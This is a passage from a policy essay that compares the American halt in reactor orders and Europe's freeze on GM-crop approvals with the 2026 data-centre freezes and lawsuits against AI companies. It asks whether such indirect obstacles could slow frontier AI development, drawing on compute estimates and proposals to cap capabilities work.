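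Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify weaker standards and a less independent regulator. The two principles at risk are the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the requirement that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has proposed a well-tested replacement for either.

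They also oppose using AI to draft licensing documents, because a small mistake could have serious consequences and engineers learn whether a plant is safe partly by working through the argument themselves. They do not think rushing will supply the power in time, since AI companies want up to 50 additional gigawatts by 2028 and a nuclear project often takes ten to twenty years.

The NRC maintains that its reviews are still thorough. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the TerraPower decision was "grounded in a rigorous and independent safety review", and in October he argued that "safety-focused, enabling regulation" reduces uncertainty and investment risk. These general assurances do not address the objections about radiation standards or independence.

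The length of a review doesn't show how thorough it was, because an agency can save time by assigning more staff as well as by asking fewer questions. *Fission for Algorithms* appeared in November 2025, before the NRC had issued any of the three permits, so it identifies risks rather than mistakes in those reviews. The concern about independence is more serious, because a president who can set the regulator's deadlines and direct it to revisit its standards has considerable influence over its decisions. If a quick review misses a flaw, the developer may have to correct it in a half-built plant, as builders did in the 1970s.

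### Federal money for large reactors

The government has also tried to get large reactors ordered. In October 2025 the Commerce Department reached a tentative agreement with Westinghouse's owners, Brookfield and Cameco, to build at least $80 billion worth of the company's reactors. The government would arrange the financing and help with permits. In return, it would receive 20 per cent of any payouts to Westinghouse's owners above $17.5 billion, according to ENR's *Feds Reach Deal With Westinghouse for $80B in Nuclear Reactor Deployments*.

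Much of the money was supposed to come from Japan. By July 2026 Japan had not committed any to a large reactor, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by Nuclear Engineering International. In September the United States also agreed a non-binding framework with South Korea for eight large reactors, worth up to $120 billion.

In June 2026 the Energy Department offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans for parts for ten AP1000s at five sites. Some parts take years to make. A reactor vessel can take 54 months, according to S&P Global's *US DOE might finance long-lead nuclear reactor components for utility group* (2026), so ordering early could bring a plant's opening forward by two or three years. The loans work in three steps, as S&P Global (2026) describes:

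1. The department chooses five of seven interested companies, which it aims to do by the end of 2026.
2. At each site, the utility and Westinghouse each commit $500 million of their own money.
3. The loan for that site becomes available, and Westinghouse orders one set of parts for two reactors.

If a utility drops out, the department can assign the parts to another. The loans average $3.5 billion per site, about a tenth of what Vogtle cost, and they do not pay for construction. Officials expect electricity from these reactors in the mid-2030s, but they have given different dates for the start of construction. *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (McDermott and Daly, 2026) reports the earliest, "by 2030". The latest, about five years from June 2026, would miss the president's target.

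### Plans without orders

As of early December 2026, no American utility has placed a firm order for a large reactor, and none is under construction. Several companies have plans:

- **V.C. Summer, South Carolina.** Brookfield may finish the two abandoned AP1000s. Santee Cooper would receive $2.7 billion and aims to keep a quarter of the plant. Brookfield will decide in the first quarter of 2028, and construction could start only then. It also needs new licences, because the NRC terminated the old ones in 2019 at the owners' request (American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*).
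- **William States Lee, South Carolina.** Duke Energy has held licences for two AP1000s since 2016. In September 2026 one of its vice presidents told a state panel that the company had "not selected a technology" for the reactor capacity it wants by 2037, according to Folks (2026), in *Duke Energy Makes a Big Nuclear Power Play*. It may build small reactors in North Carolina first.
- **Carson County, Texas.** Fermi America has applied in stages for a licence for four AP1000s and hopes to open the first in 2032.
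- **Lewis County, Kentucky.** The Nuclear Company proposed up to six AP1000s in October 2026 (Patel (2026), in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*).

Utilities hesitate mainly because nobody will take the risk of an overrun. A purchase contract does not solve this if its price is fixed. Suppose that a new AP1000 costs $1 billion more than planned, and that the owner repays this over 30 years at 8 per cent interest. The extra cost is about $89 million a year, spread over 8.8 million megawatt-hours, or

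$89 million / 8.8 million = about $10 per megawatt-hour

Vogtle went roughly $10 billion over budget per reactor, which on the same terms would add $100 per megawatt-hour. A technology company might pay a substantial premium for clean power, but probably not one that large.

According to the Washington Post analysis, technology companies will sign long contracts at high prices but are as unwilling as utilities to own a plant whose cost could run out of control. Armond Cohen of the Clean Air Task Force, which supports nuclear power, said that a utility could accept a price of $15 billion but fears that the reactor will cost $17 billion and shareholders will have to pay the difference. Calvin Butler, the chief executive of the utility Exelon, said, "I wouldn't build a nuclear plant" (E&E News' *Cost-conscious utilities resist Trump's push for nuclear revival*).

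Utilities most want insurance against cost overruns, Kaufman reported in early 2026 in *Trump admin courts Westinghouse rivals amid slow talks on new nuclear*. Two senators had introduced a bill that would cover up to $3.6 billion, about a sixth of Vogtle's overrun.

### What has ended

The long licensing delays have mostly ended, at least for construction permits. Orders have resumed only for small and experimental reactors, and TerraPower's plant is the clearest example. Approval has not been the main obstacle to large reactors for years. Six licensed AP1000s and similar reactors were still unbuilt in 2026, and their owners could have ordered them without waiting for Congress or the president to speed up approvals.

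A de facto moratorium can outlast the rules that helped to cause it, because the loss of suppliers and experienced workers keeps costs high. Faster reviews alone cannot reverse this. Someone also has to pay for the first few plants and accept that they may go badly over budget.

The European freeze on GM imports was much easier to undo, because sellers and buyers were ready and the Commission could restart trade by approving a product. The NRC cannot make a utility buy a reactor it has approved.

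## Data-centre freezes, copyright suits and liability claims against AI, 2024–2026

The data centres behind the new demand for reactors have also met opposition. In 2026 New York and Texas stopped approving large data centres, and hundreds of cities and counties imposed freezes. AI companies have been sued over the books they used for training and over harm to their users. Neither the freezes nor the lawsuits prohibit anyone from developing AI, and most of the freezes are openly declared pauses rather than de facto moratoria.

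### New York's order and the bill behind it

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide freeze on large data centres in the United States. It told the state's environment department to pause certain permit applications. The order applies to data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of a large reactor's output, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It covers expansions as well as new sites. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and the order exempts centres that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

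Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but the order sets no end date (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The freeze ends when another state agency finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and their neighbours. California's 1976 nuclear law also set a condition for ending a halt rather than a date, and it was still in force fifty years later. New York's condition is much easier to meet, since the state only has to complete its own study.

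The legislature had already passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The two measures differ in what they leave alone:

| | Executive order | Bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of centre affected by the freeze | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
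| Length | Until the study is complete | One year |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if the permit application was complete before the order | Exempt if construction has begun when the law takes effect |
| Existing centres | Unaffected unless they expand | Can renew and modify their permits, but face some new requirements |

The bill would also set renewable-energy and labour rules for data centres of 5 megawatts or more and make large ones pay for programmes in their host communities. Hochul issued the order to give the government time to work through the bill, according to Facilities Dive. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, the law firm Hodgson Russ thought she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached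 her on 2 December and that environmental groups were urging her to sign it.

The order probably matters little to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. New York has not attracted the biggest data centres, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). By May 2026, developers had asked to connect almost 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, with more than 8 gigawatts joining the queue in 2025. But many of these data centres would never have been built, because joining the queue costs far less than building.

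### Texas, Maine and Congress

The Texas freeze could matter more, because the state had welcomed data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Regulators and the main grid operator had to stop approving connections until the audit was complete (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

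A halt to grid connections does not stop a company that generates its own electricity on site. In *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This probably blocks much on-site generation too, since gas turbines need air permits. Neither order shut down data centres already running.

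Maine nearly acted before either state. In the spring its legislature passed a freeze until November 2027 on new data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. Legislators have proposed moratoria in at least a dozen states, but by July none had become law.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres, to last until Congress had passed laws to protect the public, workers and the environment. Unlike under a state freeze, developers could not build in another state instead. Congress has not passed the bill. Unless it does so before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

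### City and county freezes

Local freezes have spread much faster than state ones. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban by 7 October 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). At the end of June, the count since 2023 had been just over 300, most from 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026).

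Other counts are lower. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* describes an investor's dashboard that listed 55 active moratoria in April and 183 in August. This count excludes moratoria that have expired. No official register exists, so each tracker depends on what its makers find, but all of them show a steep rise.

Voters backed tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). In California, cities and counties had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

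Most local freezes are temporary and give officials time to write rules, as Aton (2026) explains in *Coming to a county near you*. The freeze in Edmond, Oklahoma, is fairly typical in length but strict in scope. The city will not accept applications for the rezoning or building permits that a company needs to build, expand or operate a data centre, and on 9 November the council extended the freeze until 30 June 2027. A few places have gone further, such as Independence County, Arkansas, which has a moratorium through 2031 because officials worry about the water supply.

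Nobody had proposed a particular data centre in Independence County. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several other places that acted before any developer applied. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year freeze after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, where the freeze does not apply.

Location also limits the effect of local freezes. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). A developer can often find another county, but it then has to start again with new officials and new rules. Aton notes that hundreds of local governments are harder to lobby than a few dozen statehouses.

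### How much construction the opposition has stopped

The most quoted tally of data-centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. For the second quarter of 2026, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The first-quarter figure was $130 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Data Center Watch sells its reports to people who worry about political risk, so it benefits if the risk looks large.

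Together the two quarters come to $198 billion, but this total is not directly comparable with technology companies' annual capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, based on the sum of the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The $198 billion includes the full value of each project, whether opponents stopped it or delayed it for three months, although its owner would have spent the money over several years. It also does not subtract what a company builds elsewhere instead.

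Electrical capacity is a better measure, and SemiAnalysis has used it to check the freezes project by project. Its October audit, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium. Only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late:

2.3 / 21 = 11 per cent of the capacity in those areas

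2.3 / 38 = 6 per cent of the capacity due to open nationwide in 2027

The other projects were unaffected because the moratorium did not cover their sites, did not apply to any permit they still needed, or would expire too soon to delay them.

This is the best available tally of how much the local freezes have delayed construction, but it probably understates the delay from all freezes together because it leaves out the Texas halt on environmental permits. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the result too, since it sells forecasts of data-centre construction that would look bad if opposition stopped much of it. Its method is still the stronger of the two for this purpose, because SemiAnalysis checks whether a particular freeze affects a particular building.

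Estimates of how much data-centre capacity is under construction differ widely. In February the data firm Sightline Climate found no signs of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity announced for 2026, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)). Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* estimates that in the United States about 12 gigawatts were announced for the year and 5 are under construction.

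SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts of capacity to open in the United States in 2026, several times as much. (The 21 gigawatts in areas with a moratorium is a separate figure.) In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that the gloomier estimates come from people who have not gone through each site's filings. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent in the first half of that year, before the New York and Texas orders.

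Even if the lower figures are right, local opposition explains only part of the shortfall. Sightline Climate also blames scarce power and a shortage of grid equipment, and Gradient Flow adds shortages of transformers, chips and skilled workers. A six-month moratorium does not delay a project that would be waiting for a transformer anyway.

No public evidence shows that a freeze has measurably delayed any frontier AI developer. A small delay would be hard for outsiders to see, because a company can move a training run to another site or rent computing power. A large delay would probably show up in forecasts for the biggest cloud companies, but those forecasts have barely changed. The Texas halt is the freeze most likely to cause a measurable delay, but it had been in force for only four months by early December.

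### Copyright and liability payments

In September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors' lawyers called it the largest copyright recovery on record. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that collecting pirated copies of them was not, so a developer could avoid a similar settlement by buying its books. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the same month, almost nine times the settlement. The settlement equals 0.2 per cent of the $740 billion that the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

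The cost of liability claims is harder to establish because companies often settle in private. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, for an undisclosed amount, several suits by families who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or self-harm. Character.AI had by then stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so the suits probably affected the product more than either company's budget. A payment would have to be enormous to affect Google's investment plans, since one per cent of the capital spending that its parent, Alphabet, planned for 2026 is about $2 billion.

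### The nuclear counterparts

Data-centre permit freezes most closely resemble the nuclear licensing hearings of the 1970s. But those hearings belonged to a single federal system in which a dispute at one plant could affect every reactor in the country, whereas a county's moratorium applies only within that county. Most freezes also affect projects early, when the developer has spent little and a delay costs much less than it did at a nearly finished reactor.

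A finished data centre that cannot get a grid connection would be closer to Seabrook. Suppose that it contains $10 billion worth of chips, which lose a fifth of their value each year. A year's wait would then cost

$10 billion × 0.20 = $2 billion

before interest. Unlike the owner of a reactor, however, the company could move its most valuable equipment to another site.

Electricity rate cases are the counterpart of prudence reviews, since in both a state commission decides who pays for expensive power projects. A New Jersey law of July 2026 created a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who want New York to do the same. New York's order directs regulators to consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. Other customers would then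 not have to pay for unneeded power lines and plants if the demand fails to appear.

A data centre's owner can usually learn the rate before building, whereas a utility faced its prudence review afterwards. The sums are also smaller. If a commission added $20 per megawatt-hour to the price for a centre that draws 1,000 megawatts all year, the owner would pay

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $20 = $175 million

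more a year, or about 0.1 per cent of what Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

Copyright and liability damages resemble disallowances because both leave shareholders with a cost after the company has acted. The shareholders' loss at Nine Mile Point 2 was only somewhat larger than Anthropic's settlement, but it was a much heavier burden for the utilities. Their allowed return kept them from recovering it later through unusually high profits, a limit that AI developers don't face.

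## Do the two cases show that AI can be slowed indirectly?

The two cases show that permits, lawsuits and reluctant officials can hold a technology back for years without a ban. They are weaker evidence that the same methods would slow AI substantially, mainly because developers can keep improving their models in existing data centres.

### Who draws which lesson

Jeffrey Heninger draws the most hopeful lesson for people who want AI to slow down. In his 2023 AI Impacts essay, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse. In fact, regulation made new reactors uneconomical while other industries kept growing, although utilities did finish dozens of reactors they had already started. Heninger thinks a similar future for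 AI is plausible, though he does not claim to have proved it, and he disagrees with writers who expect a long halt to require a global police state.

Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, treats the European campaign against GM crops as a precedent for protests against AI, in which Harrison has taken part. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of the GM freeze by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the probability of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30. These are personal judgements, most of them based on a few hours of reading per case, though Harrison studied the GM campaign in more depth. Harrison concludes that protesters do better when experts are pressing governments for the same thing and an event has already alarmed the public. European campaigners had the support of Green ministers, and mad cow disease was in the news, whereas AI protesters in 2023 had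 no governing party as an ally.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected many more examples of restraint, including abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, weather weapons and a Soviet internet. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies nobody built leave few traces. But he doesn't conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

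Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that Americans strictly regulate drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. They regret much of this regulation, including the rules that they believe destroyed the nuclear industry, but take it as proof that governments can impede a technology when they want to. Their examples vary a great deal in strength. Hairdressing is a weak one, because licensing may make haircuts more expensive but has not stopped people from getting them.

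Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House communications official, considers the nuclear stop a warning. In the Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), he argues that the United States lost its ability to build reactors because of opponents, while China went on to operate 61 and start 39 more. Pfeiffer and Heninger largely agree about what happened to nuclear power but disagree about whether it should be repeated. Pfeiffer wrongly describes the stop as a "temporary" pause that became permanent. Nobody had declared a pause on reactor orders, so the case doesn't show that a one-year freeze on data centres would last for decades.

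### The argument from precedent

Anyone who wants to infer from these cases that indirect obstacles could slow AI has to defend five claims:

1. Obstacles, rather than a lack of demand, stopped both technologies.
2. AI shares the features that made this possible, such as large fixed sites, long construction, many chances to block a project and visible local costs.
3. When companies cannot build or sell a technology, they also develop it more slowly.
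4. Other countries do not make up the difference.
5. The delay comes soon enough and lasts long enough to matter.

### Did obstacles stop both technologies?

The European case supports the claim well, because companies kept applying while governments and the Commission held approvals back. The American case supports it only in part, because falling demand and expensive borrowing ended the boom in reactor orders. Obstacles explain more of what happened in the years that followed.

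A weaker version of the argument is that obstacles can hold back a technology once buyers are already hesitating. The American evidence fits this version, but AI developers are not hesitating, and one that loses a site today has strong reason to find another. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

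This could change if investors lost confidence in AI. In a slump, a company might cancel the data centres with slow permits or expensive grid connections, and stricter rules could then discourage it from building again when demand returned. The nuclear precedent is therefore more relevant to an AI industry in a slump than to the present one.

### Is AI as easy to obstruct?

Data centres, like reactors, have neighbours who worry about noise, water use and electricity bills. GM crops raised none of these local concerns and needed no large sites or long construction, yet Europe took less time to stop approving them than American utilities took to stop ordering reactors.

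The two technologies did share one important feature. In both cases companies needed approval to proceed, whereas American developers can train an AI model without any such approval.

| | US reactors | GM crops in the EU | Frontier AI in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval a company cannot avoid | Federal licence | EU approval | None for training a model |
| Construction time | About ten years by the early 1980s | None | 12 to 18 months for a data centre |
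| Ways around a refusal | Another site, but under the same regulator | None within the EU | Another county or state, or rented computing power |
| Main target of opponents | The reactor | The crop | Often the building rather than the model |

The last difference makes opposition easier for AI companies to address. A company can answer many complaints about a data centre by paying for its own power supply or choosing a remote site, whereas growing GM maize in a more remote place would not have satisfied its opponents.

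Maas also lists conditions that helped earlier cases of restraint: long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks all of them are absent or weaker for AI.

Heninger replies that AI also has weak points. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, and the computing power behind leading models is expensive and easy to track. This is a good argument that governments could regulate AI directly, but it gives little support to the idea of slowing AI through zoning boards and copyright suits, which have no power over the chip makers.

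### Does research slow when construction stops?

Reactor design stagnated after construction slowed. Heninger notes that an experimental molten-salt reactor in north-western China, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows an American experiment from the 1960s that produced 7 megawatts. A Chinese pebble-bed reactor that began producing power in 2021 follows a German one that started up in 1967. Engineers learn much about reactors by building and running them, so they learned more slowly when there were fewer projects. GM companies also cut research when they could not sell their crops in Europe.

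AI developers can do much of their research in buildings they already have. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

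In March 2026, an advocate of a treaty to ban superintelligence argued against the Sanders bill for a national data-centre moratorium, saying that even a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies would spend their money on research or on power supplies for when construction resumed.

But researchers looking for better algorithms need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. How much it contributes is disputed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, according to Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli puts the share below half.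 A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test those ideas, which also speeds up research. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict research computing.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a company loses half of its research computing power and keeps the same labour, its speed falls to 73 per cent of what it was (0.5^0.45). Its speed would halve only if it lost almost four-fifths of that computing power.

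The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a one-year freeze. Suppose a company's research computing power would have quadrupled over the year, in line with Anthropic's spending, but the freeze keeps it flat. With the same labour, the company ends the year almost three months behind where it would otherwise have been. If its computing power then grows at the old rate from the lower level, the company is more than six months behind after another year. If it can instead buy all the computing power it missed as soon as the freeze ends, the gap shrinks.

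The critic's estimate of a few months is therefore about right, even for a freeze that stops all growth. A real freeze would probably have less effect, because data centres already under construction would still open. But AI agents now do part of the research labour and need computing power themselves, so a freeze could reduce both terms in the formula.

Some new methods also work well only in very large training runs, which a company might be unable to run during a freeze. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 10 to 50 times as efficient as its predecessors at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks this would slow research on fixed computing power only slightly. Companies probably measure their algorithmic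 progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. This is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would test it.

Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically in a long pause, as investors and researchers move to other industries. That is believable for a pause as long as the nuclear one, but few investors or researchers would have a reason to leave if they expected the pause to end within a year.

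### Would other countries make up the difference?

Heninger argues that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to build. Other countries can copy a technology much more easily once it exists. During the pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective.

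Both technologies remained in use elsewhere. China kept building reactors, and farmers outside Europe planted far more GM crops. For AI, continued development matters more than continued use, and here the two cases differ. The United States led the world in reactor technology, and new designs became rare almost everywhere after it stopped ordering reactors. Europe was only one of several centres of GM research, and American companies continued their work.

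If AI development stopped in the United States, the leading country would have stopped, as in the nuclear case, but a strong industry would remain elsewhere, as in the GM case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, which Epoch AI describes as a frontier model, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, even though American export controls limited its access to the best chips. A cluster of 10,000 of the chips it used could do that in about twelve days.

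Followers also need less computing power every year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, estimates that the computing power needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 found a factor of about three. At the lower end of MIRI's range, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 6 × 10^24 next year. The estimate probably overstates how fast a leading company could advance on fixed computing power, since followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. It is therefore more useful for judging how quickly other countries could catch up with a leader that had stopped.

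Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the objection. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters will fail if frontier models need so little computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the most capable ones, and that more dangerous abilities may still require more computing power.

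The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman believes that general-purpose technologies always spread in the end. Harrison accepts that this may be true, but answers that it can take a very long time. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press until 1727. An American stop could gain time even if China eventually overtook the United States, but how much would depend on how far behind China was at the start.

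### Would the delay come in time?

Neither stop formed quickly. The time from the opponents' first major success to the stop itself gives a rough idea of the pace:

| | First major success | Stop | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reactors | Calvert Cliffs ruling, July 1971 | Last orders, 1978 | About 7 years |
| GM crops in the EU | First national bans, February 1997 | Five governments' declaration, June 1999 | 2 years 4 months |

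If New York's order of July 2026 is a comparable first success, a general stop in American data-centre approvals would come in late 2028 at the European pace and around 2033 at the nuclear pace. Buildings already under construction would keep opening for at least another year. These dates depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of starting points, and a stop could come sooner because local freezes on data centres have spread faster than opposition to reactors did.

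In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration keeps compounding. On that schedule, even a de facto moratorium that formed as quickly as Europe's did on GMO approvals would come about a year too late.

Cotra, who works at METR, calls this a "naive extrapolation", and there are good reasons to doubt it. It starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If less than half of the acceleration comes from AI itself, as Tadepalli thinks, the compounding would be weaker. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a stop that took as long to form as the nuclear or the GMO one would still come well before it.

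The precedents are better evidence of how long a stop can last. No American utility started building a new reactor for more than three decades, and the EU has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation since 1998. Heninger notes that most historical pauses with a worldwide effect lasted about fifty years, which is little evidence of whether anyone could maintain one for a thousand.

Harrison suggests that even a short pause might be vital for humanity's survival, but that depends on how people use it. Three months could be valuable if a government is about to pass a safety law or researchers are close to solving a problem, but a county that freezes permits because of its water supply has no plan for using the time.

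### What the nuclear stop cost

Old reactors kept running after new orders stopped, while utilities met much of the growth in demand with coal and later gas. AI Impacts estimates what the United States gave up by asking what would happen if reactors produced another fifth of its electricity. That is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much again as American reactors generate now. If each megawatt-hour cost $20 less than from coal, the saving would be

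800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

The other benefits are lower carbon emissions, valued at $51 a tonne, and cleaner air:

| Fuel that reactors replace | Cheaper electricity per year | Climate damage avoided per year | Early deaths avoided per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Gas | About zero | $20 billion | 2,000 |

The death toll from coal assumes 25 deaths for every million megawatt-hours, compared with 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power.

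The estimate's weakest assumption is the number of reactors. Producing that much electricity would take about 100 more large reactors, but a rough calculation from utilities' coal plans suggests that obstacles may have prevented only about 13 from opening between 1988 and 1991. Each year, those 13 would have produced about 100 million megawatt-hours and avoided some 2,600 early deaths if they had replaced coal, or 300 if they had replaced gas. The number prevented could be larger, because the calculation covers only four years of openings.

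The $20 saving is also doubtful because it assumes that better regulation would make American reactors about as cheap as South Korean ones. Regulation was not the only reason American reactors cost more. The higher death toll is a better estimate for the past than for the present, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022. For it to hold now, the extra reactors would have to replace every remaining coal plant.

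Germany offers firmer evidence because it closed running reactors. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at only $0.2 billion. Giving up nuclear power can therefore kill people, but these estimates are for a legal phase-out, not a stop in new orders.

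Stopping AI would cause losses of this kind too, and they would be harder to estimate, because they include medicines and other inventions that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky and Soares would exempt medical AI from a ban, as long as it has adequate oversight and does not become dangerously general. They also think society could speed up progress in other fields, for instance by allowing more nuclear plants.

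### Can an indirect stop be aimed?

Both de facto moratoria halted good projects along with bad ones. Even utilities that built reactors at low cost, such as Duke Power, cancelled some, and the European freeze held up crops that the EU's own scientists had cleared.

A freeze on new data centres would be even harder to aim at dangerous AI. People who want to slow AI mostly fear models more capable than today's. The nuclear pattern, in which old plants keep running and nobody builds new ones, might suit them well if it applied to models. But developers can train new models in existing data centres. If computing power becomes scarce, a developer may also choose to give less of it to customers or safety research before it slows work on the next model.

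Restricting one part of development can also push companies towards another. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of later training by trial and error. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could encourage companies to rely more on that later stage, which might bring its own safety risks.

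*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In its example, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company would log every computing job, sort jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

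Separating capabilities work from safety research is difficult even with full access to a company's records. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. An official deciding on a building permit cannot apply such a definition, because the same data centre can do both kinds of work and switch between them after it opens.
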